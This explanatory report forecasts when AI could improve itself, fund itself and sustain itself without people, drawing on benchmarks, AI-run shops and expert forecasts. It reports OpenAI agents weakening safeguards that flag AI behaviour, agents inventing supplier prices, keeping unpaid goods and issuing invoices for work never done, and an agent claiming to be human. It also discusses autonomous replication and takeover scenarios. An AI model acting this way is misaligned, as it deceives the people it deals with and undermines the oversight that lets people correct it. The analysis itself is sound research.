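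Grendel1209 (2026) writes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so similar help from AI should produce a similar acceleration at OpenAI. Agent use rose about tenfold after July and code per contributor also rose steeply, but experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. If progress comes from experiments, much of the extra code may have had little effect. Agents may also have helped researchers choose better experiments rather than run more.

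### When improvement speeds up by itself

People still lead most research at these companies, which keep buying chips. The fourth premise is about what would happen if AI did all the research. We assume the number of chips stays fixed to isolate the effect of better software.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A doubling of total research therefore makes research 2^r times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, so it takes

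2/2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each is quicker than the last, and below 1, each is slower. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases look like this:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software efficiency per doubling of research | 1.62-fold | 2.30-fold |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 | 0.87 |
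| Time for ten doublings of research | 30 years | 5.8 years |
| Software efficiency after ten doublings | 128-fold | 4,096-fold |

With r = 0.7, improvement never stops, but the tenth doubling takes six and a half years. With r = 1.2, the tenth takes under three and a half months, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. The practical question is how much AI improves before then.

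Davidson and Eth (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that past improvements in algorithms suggest the feedback from AI automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Their evidence comes from a period when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each doubling of researchers would have achieved without more computing power.

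### Limits from computing power

The simple condition leaves out two things: better AI may be smarter as well as more numerous, and research needs experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages that correspond to these factors. Let m be the number of doublings of research labour for each doubling of software efficiency, and let a be the number of doublings of research effort for each doubling of labour on fixed chips. Improvement then speeds up if

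m × a × r > 1.

The earlier calculation set m and a to 1, but in Greenblatt's model a is 0.55. If m stays at 1, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for improvement to speed up. An r of 1.2, which seemed explosive before, would give a product r × m × a of only 0.66. If better AI is also so much smarter that m is 2, the product is 1.32 and improvement speeds up again.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for a high *m*, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in research labour. He sees weaker evidence about *a*. Progress doubled without a shortage of compute, which counts against the view that a shortage would immediately stop any acceleration, but a shortage could still appear later. The doubling is even weaker evidence if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's research compute also grew faster.

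Treating a as constant means assuming that labour can replace compute just as easily however scarce compute becomes, so that σ, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1. If σ is 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett took from American manufacturing, and labour and compute start with equal weights, a begins at 0.5. It falls to 0.27 once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.12 after a hundredfold increase. The product of m and r would have to exceed 2 at first, then 3.7, then 8.2, so improvement on fixed chips would almost certainly slow down. If σ were above 1, a would rise towards 1 as labour grew, and compute would matter less and less.

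Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model put it well above 1. A second model, which accounted for experiments on the most advanced systems becoming more expensive as the systems grow, put it near zero. The estimates have opposite implications, and the choice between them depends on whether small experiments are good enough to find improvements for large models. Davidson also raises the possibility that some methods only show their value at a larger scale, in which case even a vast number of AI researchers could not discover them without bigger computers.

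Events at OpenAI suggest that compute is already scarce. In August the company restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model, and the compute they used for reinforcement learning on such models fell by 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. The researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as we would expect if they have more ideas than they have compute to test. The levelling off in experiments per researcher is also consistent with a compute shortage.

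The first half of the fourth premise is well supported, since newer models help more with research than older ones. It is not yet clear whether they help enough for improvement to continue without more chips, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never speeds up beyond that.

### If self-improvement comes first

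AI could improve itself before people delegate work in general, the reverse of the order in the delegation argument, because much AI research is unusually easy to check. For example, a program can test whether a new training method makes models learn faster by training two small models, one with the method and one without, and comparing their scores. If a person can check a three-hour task in five minutes, delegating it saves time at any success rate above 2.8%. For the office assignments in GDPval, the threshold is about 27%.

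Automatic checks also reduce the time people lose to failed attempts. An agent with a 25% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A program can pick out the training method that worked, while someone who orders ten versions of an advertisement has to watch them all to choose one.

Chan and colleagues note that many of the AI companies' recent products focus on software engineering, a key part of AI research. OpenAI describes its current system as an automated research intern and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not announced a target date for an automated accountant or animator.

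Yet the easy checks cover only part of research. They can show which of two methods scores higher, but not whether the score measures anything useful or which question to study next. METR's finding of doubled progress likewise applies to well-specified tasks. AI that improved itself by such measures might become extremely good at coding but stay poor at judgement. That could be enough for self-improvement if the main benefit of good judgement is needing fewer experiments, and AI can test thousands of bad ideas. But AI can't test every idea if each experiment takes months on a large computer.

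The checks also have to remain reliable when the agents they apply to can alter them. In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent that writes research code may also be able to alter the tests of that code. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could increase the amount of work to review while leaving fewer people who know the systems well enough to find mistakes. Research might then be easy to check only as long as people do enough of it themselves.

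If AI could improve itself before it could do most other jobs, slow progress in those jobs would be poor evidence that self-improvement was far away. AI might be improving its own software every week while still failing at most freelance projects. Self-improvement would then make it possible to delegate work in general, which is the opposite of what the delegation argument assumes.

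## What AI would need to keep itself running without people

An AI that improves its own software still needs computers, electricity and replacement parts. A self-funding AI would earn enough money to rent its computers, while people continued to run the data centres and power stations. A self-sustaining AI would use robots and other machines to do all the work itself, from mining raw materials to running the data centres. If people vanished, a self-funding AI would stop within days because nobody would be left to supply its computing and electricity.

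The last premise of the delegation argument is that a self-improving AI soon runs everything it depends on, which would make it self-sustaining. Self-funding, where an AI pays its own bills, is much easier to achieve, and researchers can test it now. It also matters in its own right, because a self-funding AI would no longer need an owner who wanted it to keep running.

### Replicating and earning a living

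Safety researchers call an AI's ability to keep itself running without people "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI has this ability if it can start with a rented computer, a copy of itself and a little money, earn more than it costs to run, spend the surplus on more copies, and adapt when a website closes or a bank changes its rules.

A small difference in earnings can determine whether a population of AI copies grows or dies out. Suppose each copy costs $10 a day to run and earns $11. Ten copies have a surplus of $10 a day, enough to run an eleventh, so the population grows by 10% a day and doubles about once a week. If each copy earns $9 instead, the population dies out when its savings are gone. Even the profitable population's growth would slow once its copies competed for the same customers.

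RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tested some of the abilities an AI would need to keep itself running, such as obtaining money and computers, installing a copy of itself and keeping that copy running. With ten attempts per task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

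An AI's success rates on separate steps overstate its chance of replicating itself. If four independent steps each succeed 60% of the time, all four succeed only 13% of the time. Tests of separate steps also don't show whether an AI can keep earning money for months.

### A simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent that loses track of its plans will do badly.

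Vending-Bench scores have risen quickly. According to Futurism, Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives newer scores and the price of the computing, so readers can calculate how much money each model would have left after paying for its own computing.

| Model | Final balance | Computing cost | Profit after computing |
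|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

In the simulation, all three models cover their own costs many times over, but they are still far from the best possible result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

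The simulation may not reliably show how a model would trade in reality, because models can recognise it as a test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it remembered details from the research paper about the test and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of an exam. It placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. A model that acts oddly because it suspects a test might do better in a real shop.

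Other models may do worse in a real shop, where cheated suppliers can sue or warn each other. Opus 5.5 made up the prices a previous supplier had supposedly charged, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Andon Labs found such behaviour in all three models it tested in September, although it had never caught GPT-6 Astra lying.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a real shop in its San Francisco office, selling snacks and other goods. Claudius lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a large loss. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius if it were entering the vending business.

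Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Much of the improvement came from forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Any AI workforce that has only its own copies to check its work would face the same problem.

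People still did much of the work. They stocked the shelves, checked every purchase and rescued the agents from bad deals. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

In 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, with instructions to open a store and make a profit, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set prices and hired staff. By September $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a reporter's account excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's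 AI-run Store* (2026).

A café in Stockholm did no better under an agent built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. The agent arranged electricity and permits competently, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and on some days forgot to order bread.

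Both agents had trouble remembering. Andon Labs attributes the café's odd orders to the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, since old orders drop out of view. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. According to Planned Obsolescence, agents still lag behind people in flexible long-term memory and learning on the job, and both abilities matter more the longer an AI has to run something.

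Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without human consent, but also having to report a broken checkout tool because it couldn't work around it. The reporter who visited thought that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Felix, one of the clerks, said it was "almost like I'm running the store". These accounts could all be partly right, since an agent may choose the greeting cards while a clerk decides which of its instructions make sense. Luna, for example, has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up.

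### Starting a business from nothing

Online businesses might suit AI better than physical shops, which have to pay rent and wages. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each. At that rate, an agent that had to pay for its own computing would have spent its $300 after about 54 hours. One agent sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled all of the invoices.

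Andon Labs ran a stricter test from 30 November 2026. Each of three models started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and the rules banned unsolicited messages. The results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Astra won by spending little. An agent that did nothing would presumably have beaten it. Claude lost more money than Astra but also sold more, so its results are more encouraging for anyone hoping that AI will learn to trade.

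These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the businesses ran for only 77 hours and many human founders lose money for longer than that. Still, the simulated vending machine comes with a location and a steady stream of buyers, which a new website lacks. Current agents seem able to run an established business, at least in simulation, but not to find customers for a new one.

An AI could also fund itself by selling its labour. If it took on every kind of freelance project described earlier, its computing could cost more than it earned. But it could specialise in the kinds it does well, so self-funding AI may be closer than the shops suggest.

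### From a running chip back to the mine

Self-sustaining AI has to replace the people who provide the goods and services that money buys. The first are the technicians who replace failed parts in data centres. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year if every fault had destroyed a chip. Software can move work away from a broken chip, but a person still has to replace the chip.

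Google has used AI to control cooling in its data centres since the 2010s, but the software can't mend a leaking pipe or replace a worn pump. The densest racks of AI chips use liquid cooling, and they overheat within minutes if the pumps stop.

Automatic controls keep power stations and the grid in balance most of the time, but people deliver fuel, repair turbines and climb pylons after storms. They also restart the system when it collapses. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds, and engineers worked into the next morning to restore it. Robots have begun to help build power plants. In California, the power company AES has used them to lift solar panels into place, with people working alongside.

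Spare parts have to reach the site. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses, but it still employed about 1.5 million people. Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the lorry maker's request.

Chip factories are already highly automated, with vehicles on overhead tracks carrying silicon wafers between machines. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee expects that machines have taken over most of the routine work, and that people stay because a machine sometimes needs fixing at night by someone who knows it well.

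The machines inside those factories are harder to replace than the staff. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Specialists assemble and align each machine, which has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Ordinary machine tools are easier to replace. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots for up to 30 days at a time without anyone present, though people supply the parts and maintain the line.

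Mines are partly automated too. In May 2025 about 100 driverless electric trucks began work at the Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, but people still handle blasting and repairs. Some materials come from very few places. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, much of it from around the town of Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When a hurricane flooded the area in September 2024, mining stopped until people had cleared the roads and restored power.

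Machines in this chain do repetitive work well in places designed for them, while people do the repairs, the unusual jobs and the initial installation. A general-purpose robot would have to take over those tasks.

### Bodies and brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and Cotra thinks the robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make the existing bodies useful very quickly. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an egg without crushing it. A human body also lasts for decades and heals small injuries, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days.

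Some evidence supports each view. In Butter-Bench, Andon Labs had language models direct a robot through household errands such as passing the butter. People completed 95% of the tasks and the best model 40%, largely because the models became disoriented, which is a failure of the robot's brain. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other part, which supports Lee's view.

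Durability sets a minimum standard for self-sustaining AI. Suppose a robot works for L hours before it wears out, and making a new one takes R hours of robot labour, including the labour in the mines and factories behind it. The share of robot labour left for everything else is

1 − R/L.

If a robot works for 10,000 hours before it wears out, and building its replacement takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, four fifths of the labour is free to maintain power stations and make chips. If it lasts only 1,500 hours, the robots can't replace themselves and their number shrinks. Frequent breakdowns matter less if repairs are quick. When a robot needs ten hours of another robot's labour after every 100 hours of work, repair uses only a tenth of the robots' labour. Nobody knows how much labour a replacement would take in a supply chain without people, since people do most of the work in it today.

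### How much of the work is physical

Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count the people in it. Without such a map, the mix of jobs in American industry gives a rough estimate of the share that are mainly physical. About three quarters of jobs in mining are, as are around 70% in construction, 60% in machine building, and a little under half in electricity supply and chip-making. Any weighted average of these shares lies between about 45% and 75%. Construction and mining need many workers, so 60% is a reasonable guess for the whole chain.

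Most of these jobs would rate low for exposure. Eloundou and colleagues listed 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including power-line installers, roof bolters in mines and operators of surface-mining excavators. AI progress in office work, however fast, therefore leaves more than half of this chain almost unaffected. The ratings covered only what language models could speed up, though, so a low score doesn't show that a robot couldn't do the job.

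The other 40% would not be easy either. It includes the engineers who work out why a chip factory's output has dropped, and few of them could write down everything they know.

### If people vanished overnight

The timings below come from applying Cotra's thought experiment to the world as it is in December 2026. They are estimates and would differ a great deal between regions.

Little would change for the first few hours. Power stations would run on automatic control, and AI agents would continue their tasks. Then coal plants would run short of fuel at the burners, and ordinary faults would go unrepaired. Most large grids would probably collapse within the first day or two. Data centres would switch to batteries for several minutes and then to diesel generators, which commonly have fuel for one to three days.

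An AI that controlled the grid could save power for data centres by disconnecting homes and factories. Few if any AI agents have that control today, though Planned Obsolescence says an AI might find a creative way to keep itself running.

Nearly all AI would have stopped by the end of the first month without people. Nuclear reactors have fuel for a year or more, but their safety systems shut them down when the grid fails. Some data centres might keep running on power from a nearby hydroelectric dam, or from their own solar panels and batteries. In a sunny place, a solar farm with a peak output of 100 megawatts averages about 25 megawatts. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power about 12,500 chips, fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3.

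During the first year, these survivors would fail one at a time as filters clogged, pumps wore out and storms damaged the panels. Chip failures would be a minor cause, since at the failure rate from Meta's training run, 91% of the chips would still work after a year and 62% after five.

The order of these failures affects how much AI has to automate first. It would need to maintain power and cooling from the first day, but with a stock of chips it could put off running a chip factory for several years. It could even grow during that time, since, as Cotra notes, it could make itself smaller or more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware. An AI with a few thousand capable robots, stored parts and its own power supply might therefore last for years without being self-sustaining. To become self-sustaining, it would have to learn to make chips, and the tools that make them, before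 its existing chips wore out.

### The case for a short gap

Lee's strongest example of how much machines depend on people is the chip industry. He thinks that if everyone who works in it disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

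Cotra and Lee discuss two ways AI could get this knowledge. Companies could train AI on the work while the experts are still there, because automating it would be profitable. Or AI could become so good at learning from little data that it could restart the factory much as a capable newcomer would, by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. Such an AI wouldn't need anyone to foresee every task.

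The incentive to automate is strong in chipmaking, which is at the centre of the supply chain. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, and chip factories outside Taiwan struggle to find trained staff. Lee is less sure that robots would help, because replacing workers saves their wages but may not make the machines run faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. She also doubts that regulation or culture would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities, because AI companies can buy suppliers that are slow to automate.

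Companies further up the AI supply chain have less incentive to train AI to do their work. A firm that makes valves for the pumps in a chip factory, for example, has no special reason to do so. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, just as language models took on coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time without a separate product for each.

AI might also be able to sustain itself without robots. Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that an AI far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. These could bypass most of the present supply chain. Lee thinks a radically different technology might take decades to develop, and no experiment so far provides evidence about how fast a superintelligent AI could develop one.

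### People working under AI direction

AI could run the chain by directing human workers before robots can do all the physical work. Cotra and Lee imagine workers with cameras and earpieces who do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

Luna's shop is a small example of this gap. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the AI handles hiring, stock and prices, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. In the café, baristas took instructions over a messaging service. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent recruited its barista without help, handling the advertisement, telephone interview and offer.

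The arrangement also shows how much the people contribute. Felix sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, such as the one to look for the coaster, because following them would leave the shop floor unattended. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they can work for a bad manager without risking their wages.

Cotra and Lee differ over how many people such an economy would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because the last 1% of each job is spread across the world, and a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. A simple calculation gives a figure between theirs. Suppose the chain has 50,000 sites, including mines, substations and factories, and each needs one person present at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the chain would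 need about 250,000 people.

Those people could refuse to work, and they need food, medicine and housing, so the AI would also depend on farms and hospitals. In this halfway state, workers would need less training and the AI would need fewer experts, but it would still depend on people. This state might still matter a great deal for safety because, as Planned Obsolescence points out, AI could take control of the world while it still relied on people for key physical tasks. Cotra worries most about the point at which a few thousand willing or coerced helpers would be enough.

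### The case for a long gap

Physical products spread slowly even when they work. Lee visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. He attributes this to engineering, repairs and thin profits, not to a missing invention. Waymo has also had working driverless cars for years and is still adding cities.

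If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, the total built passes ten million in the tenth year. If each robot lasted only one year, ten million would be at work a year later, in the eleventh, because most robots are new when production grows this fast. If each lasted only a week, that would not happen until the seventeenth. Poor durability is therefore a modest obstacle unless it is extreme.

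Growth may also stop before AI can sustain itself. Lee expects companies to prefer fixed, specialised machines with a person to bring parts and repair breakdowns, which is usually cheaper than using a humanoid that does everything. Companies could then automate nearly all of each job and have no commercial reason to remove the last person. If they automated only for profit, AI would still depend on people at thousands of sites, even though it could do much more.

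### Whether self-improvement soon brings independence

A self-improving AI would help most where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. It could write better software for existing robots, diagnose faults from sensor readings, and find the right settings for a chip-making machine in fewer trials. It would help less where progress depends on waiting for results. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced chip factory, so even an excellent learner could complete only about four rounds of testing a year, though it could test many changes in each round.

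Self-improvement would bring independence sooner if it also sped up manufacturing. If robot production doubled every six months, reaching ten million robots would take about five years. If it doubled every three months, it would take about two and a half. The industries that supply motors, metals and factory space would have to double at the same pace. Independence therefore can't come within weeks or months unless AI finds a way around the present supply chain. It could take a few years if everything goes well for the AI, or several decades if robots stay fragile or companies keep people for the last 1% of the work.

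Cotra's case for a short gap relies less on self-improvement than the premise does. She expects companies to automate factories and software at the same time, so that much of the chain will already run on older AI by the time AI gains the last abilities it needs. This is a forecast about industry, and it could be right or wrong whatever happens in AI research.

Erdil and Barnett argue that better AI needs ever more chips. If they are right, independence might also come soon after self-improvement, but only because AI would already have spread through heavy industry by then.

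## Forecasts of the time between general delegation and self-sustaining AI

Extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can finish suggests a gap of a few years, but that trend covers only computer work. Some forecasters have given dates for both general delegation and self-sustaining AI, and their two dates are between about three years and several decades apart.

### From a working week to a working year

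Suppose that people can delegate work in general once agents finish 40-hour tasks half the time, as the best agents now do in software. Suppose also that AI can do research without people once its time horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours. The second threshold is 50 times as long as the first, or 5.6 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach it in 20 months, in August 2028.

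An agent that failed at half of its year-long projects would be a poor replacement for a research staff, so the 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon. If it is four to ten times shorter, it needs another 2 to 3.3 doublings to reach the same length, or 7 to 12 more months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) thinks the 80% horizon is on track to reach about six hours by the end of 2026, roughly a seventh of 40 hours.

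| Year-long horizon, counting from December 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 20 months (August 2028) | 40 months (spring 2030) |
| 80% success, if that horizon is 4 times shorter | 28 months (spring 2029) | 54 months (mid-2031) |
| 80% success, if it is 10 times shorter | 32 months (August 2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

The right-hand column uses the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. The trend could also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a year-long 50% horizon would arrive in 16 months, and a horizon of any length within three years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, notes that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

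The date of general delegation is also uncertain. If agents are about a year further behind on messy office work than on software, general delegation will arrive at the end of 2027, and the shortest estimate in the table will fall from 20 months to eight.

### Whether a year is the right length

Nobody has tested agents on tasks that take a person a year, and nobody knows what horizon AI would need to replace a research staff. The required horizon is unclear even for a narrower milestone, the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to this milestone.

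According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He estimates that horizons double every four months, so this change alone brings his forecast for an automated coder forward by about six months.

Cotra suggests that the required task length might be much shorter than a year, because teams nearly always divide up projects that take years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might split a project of any size among them. Starting from an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, agents would reach 80 hours in 11 to 16 months.

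Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. An 80% horizon of two months would take 18 to 23 months to reach, not much less than a year-long horizon would take.

A year-long horizon is only a proxy for research without people, because it is measured on software tasks with clear instructions, whereas researchers also choose questions and wait for expensive experiments. It also leaves out physical work. An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon could plan the repair of a power station but would need somebody to carry it out. By the earlier estimates, building enough robots might take another two and a half to five years. If that began only after AI could do research alone, the whole gap would be about four to ten years. It would be shorter if companies started building the robots sooner.

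### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to a measure that does not rely on time horizons, the factor U by which AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were that U was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months, and that U would be 20 when AI could replace the programmers. On these estimates, U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would give November 2027.

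A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without programmers. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a reasonable guide to how much coding it has left to take over. That is plausible for coding, where many people already let agents work for hours, but the argument would be weaker for mines and power stations, where one task that only people can do may stop everything else.

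### When AI could do research without people

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecasts when AI will reach her three thresholds for AI research. She expects adequacy, where AI makes at least some progress alone, in the next couple of years (about 2028, counting from 2026), and would not be totally shocked if it had already arrived. Parity, where losing the AI would hurt research more than losing the people, could follow a couple of years later, in about 2030. Supremacy, where the people only get in the way, would come within another year, by about 2031. She expects this last step to be short because parity would in effect give AI companies millions of researchers instead of thousands.

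Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is close to Cotra's parity, but their forecast for it is about three years earlier.

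Lifland and colleagues also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would be general delegability in the strong sense. They expect this to happen at about the same time as AI becomes able to take over its own research, or soon after.

They moved their dates mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. From this they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model run.

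They then made several new extrapolations:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |

The spread of about 16 months understates the uncertainty, because most of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, several of the dates would all move later. In August, the group similarly found that three methods agreed on when an automated coder would arrive, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, but by November he had moved his forecast for the superhuman researcher forward by about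 a year.

Members of the AI Futures Project also disagree about what happens after coding is automated. In a comment on the project's site, Lifland attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to their different estimates of how quickly AI's research judgement improves. When he puts his own estimate into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rises from 1 year to 1.75 years.

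OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a date between these forecasts and Cotra's. A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast because a company may set one to motivate its staff, and Altman has said OpenAI may miss this goal.

### When AI could sustain itself

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra called it plausible that an AI population could survive and grow without people within five to ten years. In her discussion with Lee, she called this more likely than not within ten years. Once AI research has reached supremacy, she expects the resulting AIs to learn new skills from far less data than today's AIs need. Taking over the physical supply chain would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

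Lee's median forecast is that AI will be able to sustain itself in 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that this happens within 20 years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within a decade, so his forecast is long almost entirely because of the time needed to develop robot bodies and deploy them widely. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to a hundred million or a billion affordable robots. His median therefore implies that the prototype is 30 to 40 years away.

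*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster scenario. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. It has automated most of the economy by about 2029 and could survive without people as early as 2030. The scenario assumes that rival governments push automation as fast as they can.

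Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last to be slow whatever AI can do in a laboratory. Their view doesn't imply a date for self-sustaining AI. If firms and regulators choose to keep people in control, the gap could last indefinitely.

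### A survey with two very different answers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known survey on these questions, which is now mainly of historical interest. It questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116.

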